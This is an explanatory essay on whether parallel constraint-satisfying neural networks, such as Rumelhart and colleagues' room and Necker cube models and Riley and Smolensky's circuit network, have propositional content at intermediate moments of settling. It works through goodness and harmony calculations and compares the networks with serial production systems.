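# Does a Parallel Constraint-Satisfying Network Have a Propositional Content at Each Moment of Processing?

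## The question and the terms it needs

A parallel constraint-satisfying network reaches an answer through the mutual adjustment of many simple units. Each unit repeatedly raises or lowers its activity in response to the others, until the network stops changing or changes very little. Psychologists and computer scientists have used such networks to model perception, memory and judgement, and some think the brain works roughly this way. The final state is usually easy to put into words, but it is much less clear what the intermediate states represent, if anything.

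A small model from the 1980s shows the difficulty. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, asked two people to imagine offices, living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms, and to say which of 40 descriptors ("oven", "sofa", "ceiling", "small") applied. They used the resulting 80 room descriptions to build a network with one unit for each descriptor. They did not regard this as a formal experiment, and they adjusted the data slightly to bring out certain points. They then held "ceiling" and "oven" on and let the other units run. "Coffee-cup" came on weakly, then "sink" and "refrigerator", at which point, they write, the network "concludes that the room is small". "Toaster" and "coffeepot" followed, and the network settled with 15 units on, which describe an ordinary kitchen.

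If "concludes" is meant literally, the network reasoned as far as an oven, a sink and a refrigerator, inferred that the room was small, and went on from there. On a looser reading, the word means only that one of 40 units became active between two printouts. Choosing between these readings requires terms from the study of networks and the philosophy of mind.

### Networks that settle

Every unit has an activation, which in this model is a number between 0 and 1. Each connection between units has a weight, which may be positive or negative. *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes* treats each unit as a hypothesis about the input and each weight as a constraint between two hypotheses. Ovens and refrigerators tend to occur in the same rooms, so a positive weight joins their units, and activity in one raises the activation of the other. The five size units, from "very-small" to "very-large",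 have negative weights between them, so they lower one another's activation.

These constraints are soft, meaning that none of them is absolute. The Gureckis Lab, a cognitive science research group, gives the example of reaching for the salt at a crowded table while avoiding the wine glasses, the butter and a neighbour's elbow. A good movement meets all these constraints as well as possible. Constraint satisfaction in this sense means finding the combination of values that best fits many soft constraints at once.

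The textbook chapter *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems* sets out the arithmetic (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the name of this family of models). Write aᵢ for the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ for the weight between units i and j. The net input to unit i is then

netᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + inputᵢ + biasᵢ

where the input is evidence from outside and the bias reflects how likely the hypothesis is before any evidence comes in. When the net input is positive, the activation rises by netᵢ(1 − aᵢ). When it is negative, the activation changes by netᵢaᵢ, which is a fall. A unit at 0.5 with a net input of 0.2 therefore moves to 0.6, and with a net input of −0.2 it moves to 0.4.

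No unit has information about the state of the whole network, but the units' changes improve that state by a measure called goodness. Goodness is the sum of wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ over all pairs of units, plus the sum of aᵢ(inputᵢ + biasᵢ) over all units. If the weights are the same in both directions and only one unit changes at a time, each change either raises the goodness or leaves it the same. The network settles when no change to a single unit can raise the goodness further. The settled state may be only a local maximum, because the procedure doesn't guarantee the best state overall.

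The simulation updates its units one at a time, in an order set by a random-number generator. No unit has to wait for another to finish, and no program determines which hypothesis comes up next. The simulation is therefore less like a step-by-step reasoner than its one-at-a-time updating can make it look.

The network's global state is the activity of all its units at one time. A transient state is a global state that the network passes through before it settles, and the network is in one when "small" comes on. An attractor is a state towards which the network moves from many starting points. The room network has 2⁴⁰ possible on-off states, about a trillion, but when Rumelhart and colleagues started it with "ceiling" and one other descriptor held on, it always settled into one of five, one for each type of room. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle of states, in which case the network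 never comes to rest. For example, if two units with a strong negative weight between them both receive weak support from outside, and both change at the same moment, they may switch on together, suppress each other, switch off together and start again.

A network with one unit per descriptor uses a local representation, so someone who wants to know whether there is a television in the room can look at the television unit. Rumelhart and colleagues regarded this as a simplification. They expected that in a more realistic network, "television" would be a pattern over many units, with one version for the small sets in bedrooms and another for the sets in living rooms. This is a distributed representation, in which each unit helps represent many things and may have no meaning that anyone could state in a word.

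### Propositions and the attitudes people take to them

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Philosophers often model a proposition as the set of possible situations in which it is true, so "the room is small" corresponds to all the situations in which the room is small. Adding "and it has an oven" narrows the set to those in which the room also has an oven.

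A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, supposing, doubting or wanting that something is the case. Two people can take different attitudes to the same proposition, as when one hopes for rain and the other fears it. The distinction between attitude and proposition matters for a half-settled network because, even if its state has a proposition as its content, the network's relation to that proposition might be weaker than belief, perhaps something like a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) reports a widely held view that a representation with the right content is a belief only if it is also available for inference and for deciding what to do.

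Most of a person's beliefs are inactive at any given time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief may be at the front of her mind, which makes it an occurrent belief. For the rest of the day it is a standing belief. The nearest counterpart in a network is the difference between weights, which stay the same while the network runs, and activations, which change from moment to moment. The match is loose, because a network can settle on a pattern it has no separate record of. When Rumelhart and colleagues held "bed" and "sofa" on together, their network settled on a large bedroom with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace, though it had no separate record of such a room. The question here is what content, if any, a network has halfway through a run, and that is a question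 about its activations. Whether weights can store propositions at all is a separate question for later.

### A processor that works one rule at a time

The term "intermediate conclusions" fits a production system much better than it fits a parallel constraint-satisfying network. A production system consists of a working memory, which holds a list of statements, and a set of rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". On each cycle, the system compares the rules with the memory, selects one whose condition is met, and carries out its action, which often adds a new statement to the memory. That statement may then meet the condition of another rule.

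Suppose the memory contains "there is an oven". One rule has the system write "the room is a kitchen" whenever there is an oven, and another has it write "the room is small" whenever the room is a kitchen. Anyone who stops this system after two cycles can read its conclusions off the list and tell which rule produced each one and from which earlier statement. Such a system is a serial inferential processor because it reaches definite conclusions one after another, drawing each from earlier statements. "The room is a kitchen" is an intermediate conclusion, a definite content that the system reached and then used to draw another.

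The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a decades-long dispute between classicists, who think cognition resembles a program producing strings of symbols in sequence, and connectionists, who think of it as the graded evolution of activity in a network. Some connectionists see no conflict, because they think the brain is a neural network that implements a symbol processor, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, and that both descriptions are true at different levels. So a system made of units and weights may or may not draw conclusions in sequence. Showing that a particular network does so requires an argument that its changes of state correspond to steps of inference.

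### Four questions in one

Whether a network has a propositional content at each moment is several questions in one, and a person can answer yes to some and no to others.

Content might belong to the network's whole state or only to its parts. The "small" unit has a fairly clear meaning, which the network's builders gave it and which fits its connections, but it does not follow that the state of all 40 units has one. The obvious proposal is to join the parts with "and", which gives a small room with a ceiling, an oven, a sink and a refrigerator. This also requires a rule for interpreting the units that are still off, which are most of them at this stage. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems* interprets maximum activation as accepting a hypothesis and minimum activation as rejecting it. Applied to the first state of the run, before "walls" has come on, this gives a room with a ceiling,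 an oven and no walls. The content is more sensible if an inactive unit is taken to contribute nothing to it. Any such rule for assigning contents to states is an interpretation map, and the choice of map needs a justification. With distributed representations the problem is reversed, because single units may have no statable meaning, and then a pattern over many units is the only candidate.

A network might have a content at every instant, or only after it has settled. Rumelhart and colleagues described it both ways. They called the states of a network in general "possible interpretations" and the peaks of goodness the best ones, which suggests that a transient state is already an interpretation, if a poor one. But they also wrote of the network settling into an interpretation, as though it had none before. Their printouts show the room network only after every 20 updates. If the network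 has a content at every instant, it also has one in each state between printouts, where successive states may differ only by a slight change in a single unit.

The kind of content is also an open question. A proposition is true or false, whereas the unit for "small" may have an activation of 0.6. *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems* treats this number as a degree of confidence, so the proposition is still true or false and only the attitude towards it comes in degrees. Alternatively, the content itself may be of another kind. Some philosophers think that the mind represents the world more as maps do than as sentences do. If a cartographer moves a mountain north, its distance from the coast and its direction from the oasis change with it, whereas with a list of sentences, someone would have to infer each change. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out,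 a sentence can report "some lakes east of the mountain" without specifying their number or shape, which a map cannot easily do. A half-settled network also leaves a good deal unspecified, so it is not obvious which comparison suits it better.

Finally, a succession of contents is an inference only if the later state arises because of the content of the earlier one. Someone who thinks that it is raining and concludes that the match is off has made an inference, but someone who thinks of rain and then of Spain because the words rhyme has not. Showing that a system has one content at a time is therefore not enough to show that it makes inferences. O'Brien and Opie (1998), in *The Disunity of Consciousness*, describe the common view that consciousness is a single thing at each instant and note that this view carries a commitment to one experience after another. Even if that is right, the successive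 experiences need not be connected by inference.

The room network is a hard case for this test. Its weights reflect which features occur together, so when activity spreads from "oven" to "refrigerator", it follows a connection that a sensible person might also make in thought. But each unit responds to all the units connected to it together. "Toaster" came on after "small", but "oven" and "refrigerator" were also on, and the order of updates was partly random. To find out whether "small" served as a premise, one would have to keep its unit off and see whether "toaster" still came on.

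### Four answers

One answer is that the network has a content at every moment. On this view, each global state represents one or more ways the world might be, and as the network runs, its early, rough or partly mistaken descriptions give way to better ones. This answer is most tempting when the states come in an order that a human reasoner might follow, as in a network that appears to work through a problem about an electrical circuit. People who accept it can still disagree about whether the sequence is a train of reasoning or just a series of changing contents.

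Others hold that a network has a content only at rest, and that its transient states are part of the mechanism that produces an interpretation. Rumelhart and colleagues suggested something close to this for consciousness. They supposed that settling takes a few tenths of a second and that the network then stays in nearly the same state for about half a second, so that a person is mostly aware of a sequence of settled states. Reasoning in steps would require several settlings in a row. Someone multiplying 343 by 822 on paper sees that a 6 goes under the 3 and the 2 and writes it down, and the network then settles again in response to the changed page. The intermediate conclusions occur between one settling and the next. Some philosophers go further and hold that only stable patterns of activity have any content.

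A third position makes content relative to a readout, meaning the use that another part of the system, or an experimenter's decoder, makes of a state. On this view, the half-settled pattern has no fixed meaning by itself. If a mechanism that controls speech or movement draws on it at that moment, the pattern has the content that this use gives it. A different mechanism, or the same one slightly later, might get different content from it. Dennett and Kinsbourne proposed a related view of consciousness, the Multiple Drafts model, in which the brain discriminates different features of a scene at different places and times, and no single stream brings all the results together in order. If that is right, a question about what the whole system has concluded by a given instant may have no answer until something uses the state.

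The last answer is that the momentary states have no propositional content at all. Radical connectionists can reach it because they think symbol processing was a bad guess about how the mind works and would drop it from cognitive science. They can allow that a network's states carry information and guide behaviour, and still deny that any "that"-clause captures what a state represents. The dispositional theory of belief can also lead to this answer. It identifies believing something with being disposed to act, speak and react as though it were so. On that theory a person may believe that a room is small, but the belief belongs to the person and to a pattern of behaviour over time, so there is no need to look for it in what the units are doing at a particular moment.

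## A network settling on one reading of a drawn cube

The 1986 chapter in which Rumelhart and colleagues describe the room network begins with a smaller network for interpreting a Necker cube, which is a line drawing of a transparent cube. The drawing consists of two overlapping squares, one lower and further left than the other, with lines joining their matching corners. It has two sensible readings, a cube facing left with the lower square in front and a cube facing right with the upper square in front, and people do not normally see both at once.

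The network was meant as a small example of constraint satisfaction, not as a serious account of how people see the drawing. McClelland, Mirman and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive Activation and Mutual Constraint Satisfaction in Perception and Cognition*, treat constraint satisfaction as the general way mental representations arise, and report that versions of such models still guide work on perception. The cube is a convenient test of the idea that a network has a content at every moment, because anyone can check whether a given combination of corners could belong to a real cube.

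### Sixteen hypotheses about eight corners

The drawing has eight corners, and the network has two units for each. A unit's label gives its hypothesis in three letters: front or back (F or B), upper or lower (U or L), and left or right (L or R). For example, the bottom left corner of the lower square is the front-lower-left corner (FLL) of a left-facing cube, but the back-lower-left corner (BLL) of a right-facing one. One group of eight units represents the corners of the left-facing cube, and the other group represents those of the right-facing cube.

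Every unit has five connections. Positive weights join it to the units for the three neighbouring corners in its own group. A negative weight joins it to the unit that gives the same drawn corner its other reading. Another negative weight joins it to the unit with the same label in the other group, because a cube has only one corner with each label, such as front-lower-left.

*Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems* describes a later version of the network in which positive weights are 1, negative weights are −1.5, and each unit has a bias of 0.5, which stands for the support it gets from the drawing. The program multiplies all of these by 0.4, so the working values are 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2. Three fully active neighbours add 1.2 to a unit's net input and two fully active rivals subtract 1.2, so when all five are on, their effects cancel and the bias makes the net input positive.

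In symbols, the goodness measure described earlier is

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ (inputᵢ + biasᵢ)aᵢ

where the first sum counts each pair of units once. The physicist John Hopfield, who showed that networks of this kind climb towards higher values of G, used the same quantity with the sign reversed and called it energy. Smolensky called a similar quantity harmony.

When the network has settled on the left-facing cube, the eight units in that group are at 1 and the other eight are at 0. A cube has twelve edges, so twelve positive connections link active units and contribute 12 × 0.4 = 4.8. The biases add 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, which makes G = 6.4. G is also 6.4 when the network has settled on the right-facing cube.

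The network can also settle into a mixture of the two readings. In one example from the textbook chapter, the four upper corners have their left-facing labels and the four lower corners have their right-facing labels. Only the edges of the top and bottom faces link active units, so G = 8 × 0.4 + 1.6 = 4.8. No negative connection is active, because each drawn corner has one label and no label occurs twice. This peak is lower than 6.4, but no change to a single unit raises G. For instance, the inactive FLL unit in the left-facing group has one active neighbour and two active units that inhibit it. Its net input is 0.4 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.6, so it stays off.

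The network's settings affect how often mixtures occur. The original network almost always reached one of the two proper cubes when input from the drawing was weak, but with strong input it occasionally reached what Rumelhart and colleagues call an "impossible" cube, with two front faces.

### The first six updates of a run

All units start at 0, and the program picks units at random to update. The update order in this table is invented, but the arithmetic follows the textbook's weights and update rule.

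| Update | Group | Unit | Net input | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left-facing | FLL | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | Right-facing | BLL | 0.2 − 0.6(0.20) = 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | Left-facing | FUL | 0.2 + 0.4(0.20) = 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | Left-facing | BLL | 0.2 + 0.4(0.20) − 0.6(0.08) = 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | Left-facing | FLL | 0.2 + 0.4(0.28 + 0.23) − 0.6(0.08) = 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 6 | Right-facing | BLL | 0.2 − 0.6(0.49 + 0.23) = −0.23 | 0.06 |

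The units in the first and second rows are direct rivals because both concern the same drawn corner. The second-row unit still comes on, because the first-row unit is not yet active enough to outweigh the bias. By the sixth update, the second-row unit's two rivals have become more active, so its net input is negative and its activation starts to fall. If both rivals reach 1 and none of its neighbours comes on, its net input will be −1 and its next update will take it to 0. Over these six updates, G rises from 0 to about 0.28.

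A mixture arises when early updates happen to strengthen units in both groups that are not directly connected to each other. Each unit then activates its own neighbours. By the time the two clusters interact, both are too strong for either to suppress the other.

### What a mixed state would assert

Suppose that each active unit counts as an assertion of its hypothesis, and that the content of the whole state is all of these assertions joined by "and". This rule gives the network a content at every instant of every run. At the start the content is empty, since no unit is active. After the first update, the content is that a certain drawn corner is the front-lower-left corner of a cube. Once the network has settled on the left-facing cube, the content is a complete corner-by-corner description of that cube.

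After the second update, however, the content is that the same corner is both at the front and at the back. Counting only units above a threshold, such as 0.5, would remove this contradiction. It would not help with the settled mixture, where all eight active units are at 1. According to their labels, each of the four upright lines in the drawing joins a front corner to a back corner. Both ends of a cube's upright edge are at the same depth, so no cube fits this description.

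A defender of the rule could accept that the state asserts something impossible, since people sometimes have inconsistent beliefs and perhaps a network can too. But if a proposition is the set of situations in which it is true, all contradictions are the same proposition, because none of them is true in any situation. The mixture of upper and lower halves would then have the same content as a state with two complete front faces, in which all eight "front" units are on. Yet the two states have very different scores. With two front faces, four negative connections count towards the score, one for each repeated label, and by the textbook's figures G is only 3.2 − 2.4 + 1.6 = 2.4. Explaining the network's behaviour by what its states mean would require a finer notion of content, one that separates the claims about different corners. The explanation would then rest on the contents of the individual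 units, and the content of the whole state would just be a list of them.

It is also unclear whether the network contains the contradiction. None of its negative connections rules out the mixture of halves. The eight labels conflict only if we also assume that the drawing shows a cube, and the effect of that assumption on the network is that four positive connections contribute nothing.

Early in a run, when both units for a corner have some activation, a mixed state can plausibly be interpreted as weighing the two readings against each other without asserting either. This is much less plausible for the settled mixture, where every corner has one fully active unit and one inactive unit, and no further change is due. Even early on, the hypotheses under consideration cannot be determined from the activations. If all sixteen units are at 0.5, they match the confidence of someone who knows that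 the drawing shows one of two cubes, but not which. They also match the confidence of someone who has no idea how the corners go together and thinks all 256 combinations of readings equally likely, since both people would be half confident of each label. The information that the corners go together is in the weights, which do not change during the run.

The remaining reply is that the network asserts nothing until it has settled. This deals with the contradictions in transient states, but the impossible cube, which mixes halves of the two readings, is a settled state. Rumelhart and colleagues call it a "third interpretation" of the drawing, and they are right if settling is what makes a state an interpretation. One could instead require the network to reach the highest peak of goodness. But each unit responds only to its own net input, which does not indicate whether a higher peak exists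 elsewhere. An observer could find out by comparing all 65,536 on-off states. Whether the network asserts anything would then depend on a comparison that plays no part in how it works.

### What a half-active unit might mean

The textbook suggests that an intermediate activation is a degree of confidence. Three features of the cube network cast doubt on this. Both units for a corner start at 0, which on this interpretation means that the network rejects both possible readings before it has done anything. At the end of a successful run, one of the units is at 1, although the drawing favours neither reading. And the values in between depend on the multiplier of 0.4, which sets how fast activation spreads, whereas a degree of confidence should not depend on such a setting. Lowering the multiplier to 0.1 moves the first unit in the table to 0.05 instead of 0.20, though the drawing and the relative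 strengths of the constraints are unchanged.

Interpreting activation as strength of evidence looks more promising, because a person can lack evidence for each of two incompatible hypotheses, so the zeros at the start cause no trouble. But treating the final activation as a measure of evidence counts the same evidence several times. The evidence from the drawing enters through the bias or the external input and stays constant throughout a run. Rumelhart and colleagues represent additional evidence, such as light shading on one face, as larger inputs to the units of one group, which leaves a single major peak. During a run, only the support that units give one another grows, and much of it is circular. In the table, FLL raises its neighbours FUL and BLL at the third and fourth updates, and they raise FLL at the fifth.

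The intermediate values may have no meaning and just be part of how the network settles. They let units affect one another before any of them has reached its final value. With the multiplier at 2.0, units are always at 0 or 1, and *Constraint Satisfaction in PDP Systems* reports that the network then ends in local maxima much more often. This role explains why the intermediate values exist without assuming that they have a content. The most the numbers clearly support is that one unit is ahead of its rival at a given point in a given run.

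### Blended rooms

The room network makes a stronger case for meaningful numbers, because its weights come from statistics. Rumelhart and colleagues did not train the network. They calculated each weight from the 80 room descriptions:

wᵢⱼ = ln [P(both present) × P(both absent) / (P(only i present) × P(only j present))]

If, say, 15 descriptions included both an oven and a refrigerator, one included only the oven, one only the refrigerator, and 63 neither, the weight would be ln(15 × 63), or about 6.9. Two descriptors that occur independently get a weight of zero, and two that tend to exclude each other get a negative weight. Some combinations never occurred in the data, so every combination was assumed to have at least a very small probability, which kept the weights finite. The bias is ln[P(present)/P(absent)], so a descriptor that applies to 16 of the 80 rooms has a bias of about −1.4.

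Each weight therefore has a definite meaning, which is the difference that one feature makes to the log odds of another. The activations do not inherit this meaning, because the net input adds up the weights as though each active neighbour were a separate piece of evidence. An oven, a stove and a refrigerator all indicate that the room is a kitchen, and the sum counts much the same evidence three times.

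Blends are less of a problem here than in the cube network. The network's bedroom with a sofa is unusual but possible, and its features can be joined with "and" without difficulty. Its size, large, is a sensible compromise between the network's medium default bedroom and its very large default living room. Other mixtures are much worse. Rumelhart and colleagues plotted goodness for states lying between the standard rooms and found a high plateau connecting bedroom, office and living room, but a dip well below zero among bedroom, kitchen and bathroom. So whether a mixed state has a sensible content depends partly on its subject matter, since furniture can be combined fairly freely but the corners of a cube cannot.

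The same chapter also describes, in less committal terms, the moment when the network "concludes" that the kitchen is small. Together, the five competing size units act like a blank on a form that takes one entry. As the network settles, the blank fills with the default size for the emerging room. On this description, "small" is one more detail of the kitchen, and the presence of a toaster need not follow from it.

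### One settling after another

Rumelhart and colleagues explain serial thought as a sequence of settlings, each of which is a parallel process. A set of units can have only one pattern of activity at a time, so a network that settles, receives new input and settles again goes through a series of interpretations. The new input may come from outside, as when someone watches a film, or from the results of the person's own actions, as in multiplication on paper. It may also come from a second network that predicts an action's results, so the series can continue without any change in the surroundings.

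They built a pair of networks of this kind to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The first takes a board position and settles on a move. It has 18 units for the pieces on the board, 9 for the possible moves, and 40 in between that detect patterns such as two opposing pieces in a line. The second network is nearly identical and settles on the opponent's reply. When each network's output is connected to the other's input, the pair can play an imaginary game. The term "intermediate conclusion" fits the predicted reply well, because the reply is a definite content that could be true or false, one settling produces it, and the next settling depends on it.

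It fits less well within a single settling. In one run the first network has a piece in the centre and the opponent has both upper corners. The unit that detects two opposing pieces in the top row becomes active, and the unit for a blocking move gains strength. The authors write that the system "discovers" features of the board and that the blocking move grows on the basis of these discoveries. The detector has a strong positive connection to the move unit, so this order has a clear source in the wiring, unlike the order in which features came on in the room network. But the move unit begins to rise before the detector has reached full strength. The weights are also symmetric, so the move unit supports the detector in return, whereas in an argument a decision to block is no evidence that the opponent has two in a row.

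The time scale in this proposal is assumed rather than measured. The proposal puts the boundary between essentially parallel processes and those with a serial component at about a quarter to half a second. The paper describes this part of the work as "highly speculative" and detached from any particular model.

They suppose that a person's conscious experience is determined by the average activity of a large subset of the units over a few hundred milliseconds. Settled states dominate the average because settling is usually quick. When settling is slow, the average includes changing patterns, and the experience should be "fuzzy". Transient states can therefore contribute to consciousness, but only as part of the average. The average may not match any state that the network was in. For example, if the cube network spent half of the period in each of its two proper readings, all sixteen units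 would average 0.5.

Rumelhart and colleagues think the rules of a production system can be a useful approximate description of processes that take longer than half a second. They warn against assuming that such rules also describe what happens within each step.

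## A parallel network that appears to reason step by step about a circuit

Rumelhart and colleagues placed intermediate conclusions between successive settlings. Two years earlier, a network from the same group had produced what looked like a chain of four conclusions within a single settling. Riley and Smolensky (1984), in *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving*, report that its "inferences" came in exactly the order a production system would follow.

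The network answers a question about a circuit in which a battery drives the same current through two resistors in series. The resistance R₂ rises, while R₁ and the total voltage stay the same. The question is whether the total resistance, the current, and the voltages V₁ and V₂ across the two resistors go up, go down or stay the same. Five laws connect these seven quantities. The total resistance is the sum of R₁ and R₂, and the total voltage is the sum of V₁ and V₂ (Kirchhoff's law). Ohm's law, by which voltage equals current times resistance, holds for each resistor and for the whole circuit.

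For comparison, Riley and Smolensky give a production system with four rules, which solves the problem in four cycles.

| Cycle | Condition met | Conclusion added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R₂ up, R₁ same | Total resistance up |
| 2 | Total resistance up, total voltage same | Current down |
| 3 | Current down, R₁ same | V₁ down |
| 4 | V₁ down, total voltage same | V₂ up |

Each of the first three conclusions supplies part of the condition for the next rule, so they are intermediate conclusions in the full sense.

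### Rules without a direction

Each rule in the network is a combination of changes that one of the laws allows, such as "current down, V₁ down, R₁ same". The rule does not mark one of these three parts as the conclusion and the others as the condition, so the network contains no if-then rules.

Each law connects three quantities and allows 13 combinations of changes in them. In a sum, for example, the two parts can change in nine ways. Seven of these determine the change in the total, as when both parts go up. In the other two, one part goes up and the other goes down, so the total may go up, go down or stay the same, which gives six more combinations. Five laws with 13 combinations each give 65 rules. Ohm's law accounts for 39 of them, because the network cannot store the law once and apply it to different parts of the circuit. Riley and Smolensky consider this difficulty with manipulating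 symbols the most serious weakness of their approach.

Each rule has its own node, which is either active (1) or inactive (0). Another 14 nodes, two for each of the seven quantities, bring the total to 79. The first node in each pair indicates whether the quantity has changed, and the second indicates whether it has gone up. Both take the values +1 and −1, so "down" is +1 on the first node and −1 on the second. If the first node is at −1, the quantity has stayed the same and the second node's value has no meaning. Each rule node is connected in both directions to the nodes for the quantities in its rule.

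This design makes it unusually easy to assign a proposition to the network at each moment. Every quantity is always up, down or the same, so joining the seven values with "and" gives a complete description of what has happened in the circuit. But the network already has such a description at the start, when the program has set the four unknown quantities at random. If the current happens to start at "down", the network has the right value without having worked anything out, so a conclusion must be more than the content of the state at one moment.

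### Harmony and temperature

The search for an answer depends on a measure of fit called harmony, a relative of the goodness measure in the room and cube networks. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, sets out the general theory. In the circuit network, where all rules have equal strength, the harmony of a state is

H = Σ [(agreements − disagreements) / connections − κ]

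where the sum covers the active rules only. An agreement is a connection whose sign matches the value of the node at its other end. The match parameter κ sets how good a match must be before activating a rule raises the harmony.

The rule "current down, V₁ down, R₁ same" has five connections, two for each quantity that changes and one for R₁. If the rule is active, it contributes the following amounts.

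| State of the circuit nodes | Agreements minus disagreements | Harmony at κ = 0.25 | Harmony at κ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current down, V₁ down, R₁ same | 5 − 0 = 5 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Current up, V₁ down, R₁ same | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15 |
| Current up, V₁ up, R₁ same | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 | 0.2 − 0.75 = −0.55 |

An inactive rule contributes nothing to the harmony. At the lower value of κ, activating the rule therefore raises the harmony even when the current is going the wrong way, and the active rule then makes the current more likely to reverse. At the higher value, only an exact match raises the harmony. Riley and Smolensky start with a low κ and raise it during the run, so approximate matches count early on and exact ones later. Their paper describes κ as approaching 1, while Smolensky's chapter gives its final value as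 0.75. The correct answer exactly matches one rule from each law, so its harmony at κ = 0.75 is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. No other answer to this problem can match as many rules exactly.

Smolensky (1984), in *The Mathematical Role of Self-Consistency In Parallel Computation*, explains how the network moves from one state to another. The program picks a random node, other than those that hold the given facts, and calculates the difference in harmony, ΔH, between the node's two possible values. The odds that it chooses the value with higher harmony are e^(ΔH/T) to 1. T is called the computational temperature because the same formula governs physical systems at different temperatures. For a difference of 1, the odds are about 1.3 to 1 at the starting temperature of 4.0 and about 55 to 1 at the final temperature of 0.25.

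Early choices are therefore close to random, and late ones nearly always raise the harmony. A network that started at a low temperature would favour the same answer in the long run but take far longer to find it. Gradual cooling lets the network leave the worst states quickly and then respond to smaller differences in harmony among the rest. The random changes can also represent probabilities, since the network visits better states more often.

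### Four variables lock in

Each run consisted of 400 iterations of 100 updates, or about 500 updates for every node. The three given quantities kept their values throughout, and all the rule nodes started inactive. At first the other nodes switched rapidly between their two values. They switched less often as the temperature fell, and at the end the program read off the answer, which was correct in 28 of 30 runs. With unlimited time the network would always answer a well-posed question correctly, so the two errors come from cooling it in a limited number of steps.

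Riley and Smolensky expected each unknown quantity to fluctuate for a while and then "lock in" to a value at its own temperature, with the first to do so helping to determine the next. To check this, they coded "up" as 1 and "down" as −1, and averaged each quantity over the 30 runs at every iteration. All four averages began near 0 and moved towards the correct values. They then removed the part of the graph between −0.5 and 0.5, so that each curve appears only after its average has left this band. Total resistance appears first, then the current, V₁ and V₂, as in the production system.

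Smolensky calls each update of a node a microdecision and each lasting commitment to a value a macrodecision. He admits that it is "hard to avoid anthropomorphizing the process" when watching the display. He suggests that a macrodecision has been made when a node stops flickering, although he sees "no natural formal definition" of the concept.

### Whether the order is an order of inferences

The case for treating the macrodecisions as conclusions rests on how one variable affects the next. Three of the 13 Ohm's-law rules for the whole circuit have the total voltage unchanged. One has resistance up and current down, another has resistance down and current up, and the third has both unchanged. While the total resistance flickers, each of these rules fits it some of the time. Once it locks at "up", only the rule with the current down can match exactly, and the other two lose their support,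 much as a premise rules out alternatives.

Smolensky explains the order similarly. The given quantities never change, so the rules that fit them are active most consistently, and the unknown quantities in those rules are the first to stop fluctuating. Because they now hold steady, they act on the rest of the network "somewhat like the original input". On this account, locking in has effects inside the network, so it is more than a pattern that an observer finds in a graph.

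The published evidence for the order is weaker than this explanation suggests, because it comes from averages across runs. Suppose one variable locks at iteration 200 in all 30 runs, while a second locks at iteration 100 in 12 runs and at iteration 300 in the other 18. The second variable's average stays near 0.4 from iteration 100 to iteration 300, so it appears to lock later on the graph, although it locked first in 12 runs. A variable can also average 0.5 without locking in any run, if it flickers between "up" and "down" and spends three-quarters of its time at "up".

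The result also depends on the cut-off. Total resistance and current leave the band very close together, so a different threshold might reverse them or make them coincide. Smolensky does have a measure that needs no cut-off, the specific heat:

C = (⟨H²⟩ − ⟨H⟩²) / T²

The angle brackets stand for averages. In physics, this quantity peaks when a system passes quickly from disorder to order, as when a liquid freezes. The circuit network has one pronounced peak, which occurs as total resistance and current lock. By this measure, the run contains one major change, during which two of the four supposed conclusions appear together.

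Even a reliable order would be weak evidence of inference, because the structure of the problem largely determines it. Only the total resistance follows from the given facts by a single law. The total resistance then fixes the current, which fixes V₁, which fixes V₂. Any process in which stability spreads outwards from the given facts would tend to follow this path. Smolensky compares it to the growth of crystals, which also proceeds in an order but involves no reasoning.

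Many rules also act at the same time. The node for whether the current has changed connects to all 39 Ohm's-law rules, and each update depends on all the active ones. The rules work in both directions, so "current down" supports "total resistance up" as well as the reverse. One can also work out what happened to the current without using the total resistance. If the current had risen or stayed the same, V₁ would have done likewise and V₂ would have risen, so the total voltage would have gone up. It did not, so the current must have fallen. The network contains all the rules this argument needs, and they constrain the current throughout the run.

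### An intervention on a single run

An experimenter would have to intervene in a particular run to find out whether "total resistance up" served as a premise for "current down". The experimenter could save the network's whole state after the total resistance had locked but before the current had, then continue from that state in several ways, using the same sequence of random numbers each time. One continuation would change nothing. In another, the program would hold the total resistance at "down", and in a third it would keep switching it at random, so that the total resistance gave no steady support to any value of the current.

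If the current locked at "down" at about the same time in all three continuations, the total resistance did not serve as a premise. If random switching delayed the locking and holding the resistance at "down" tended to change the current to "up", the current did depend on the resistance. The harmony function suggests some dependence. With the total resistance held at "down", no state can satisfy more than three of the five laws. Four states satisfy three laws, and the current is "up" in three of those states.

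Now suppose the program does the reverse, holding the current at "up" from the start and leaving the total resistance free. Six states then tie for best, again satisfying three laws each, and the total resistance is down in half of them. So given enough time, each quantity can influence the other. This mutual adjustment is not yet a step from premise to conclusion.

An inference from resistance to current would require that, at some point in the run, the current stops affecting the resistance while the resistance still affects the current. In that case, just after the total resistance had locked, forcing the current to "up" would not change the resistance, but forcing the resistance to "down" would still change the current. If each intervention changed the other quantity, the two values would be parts of a single joint decision. The result might differ between runs, so that only some runs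 contained a sequence of conclusions.

### A description that is only approximately true

Smolensky thinks the production system's rules are "just descriptive entities" that summarize what the network can reliably work out in one cooling. He does not think the network contains them. He compares them to Kepler's laws, which describe the planets' orbits neatly, although Newton's different laws govern how the planets move from moment to moment.

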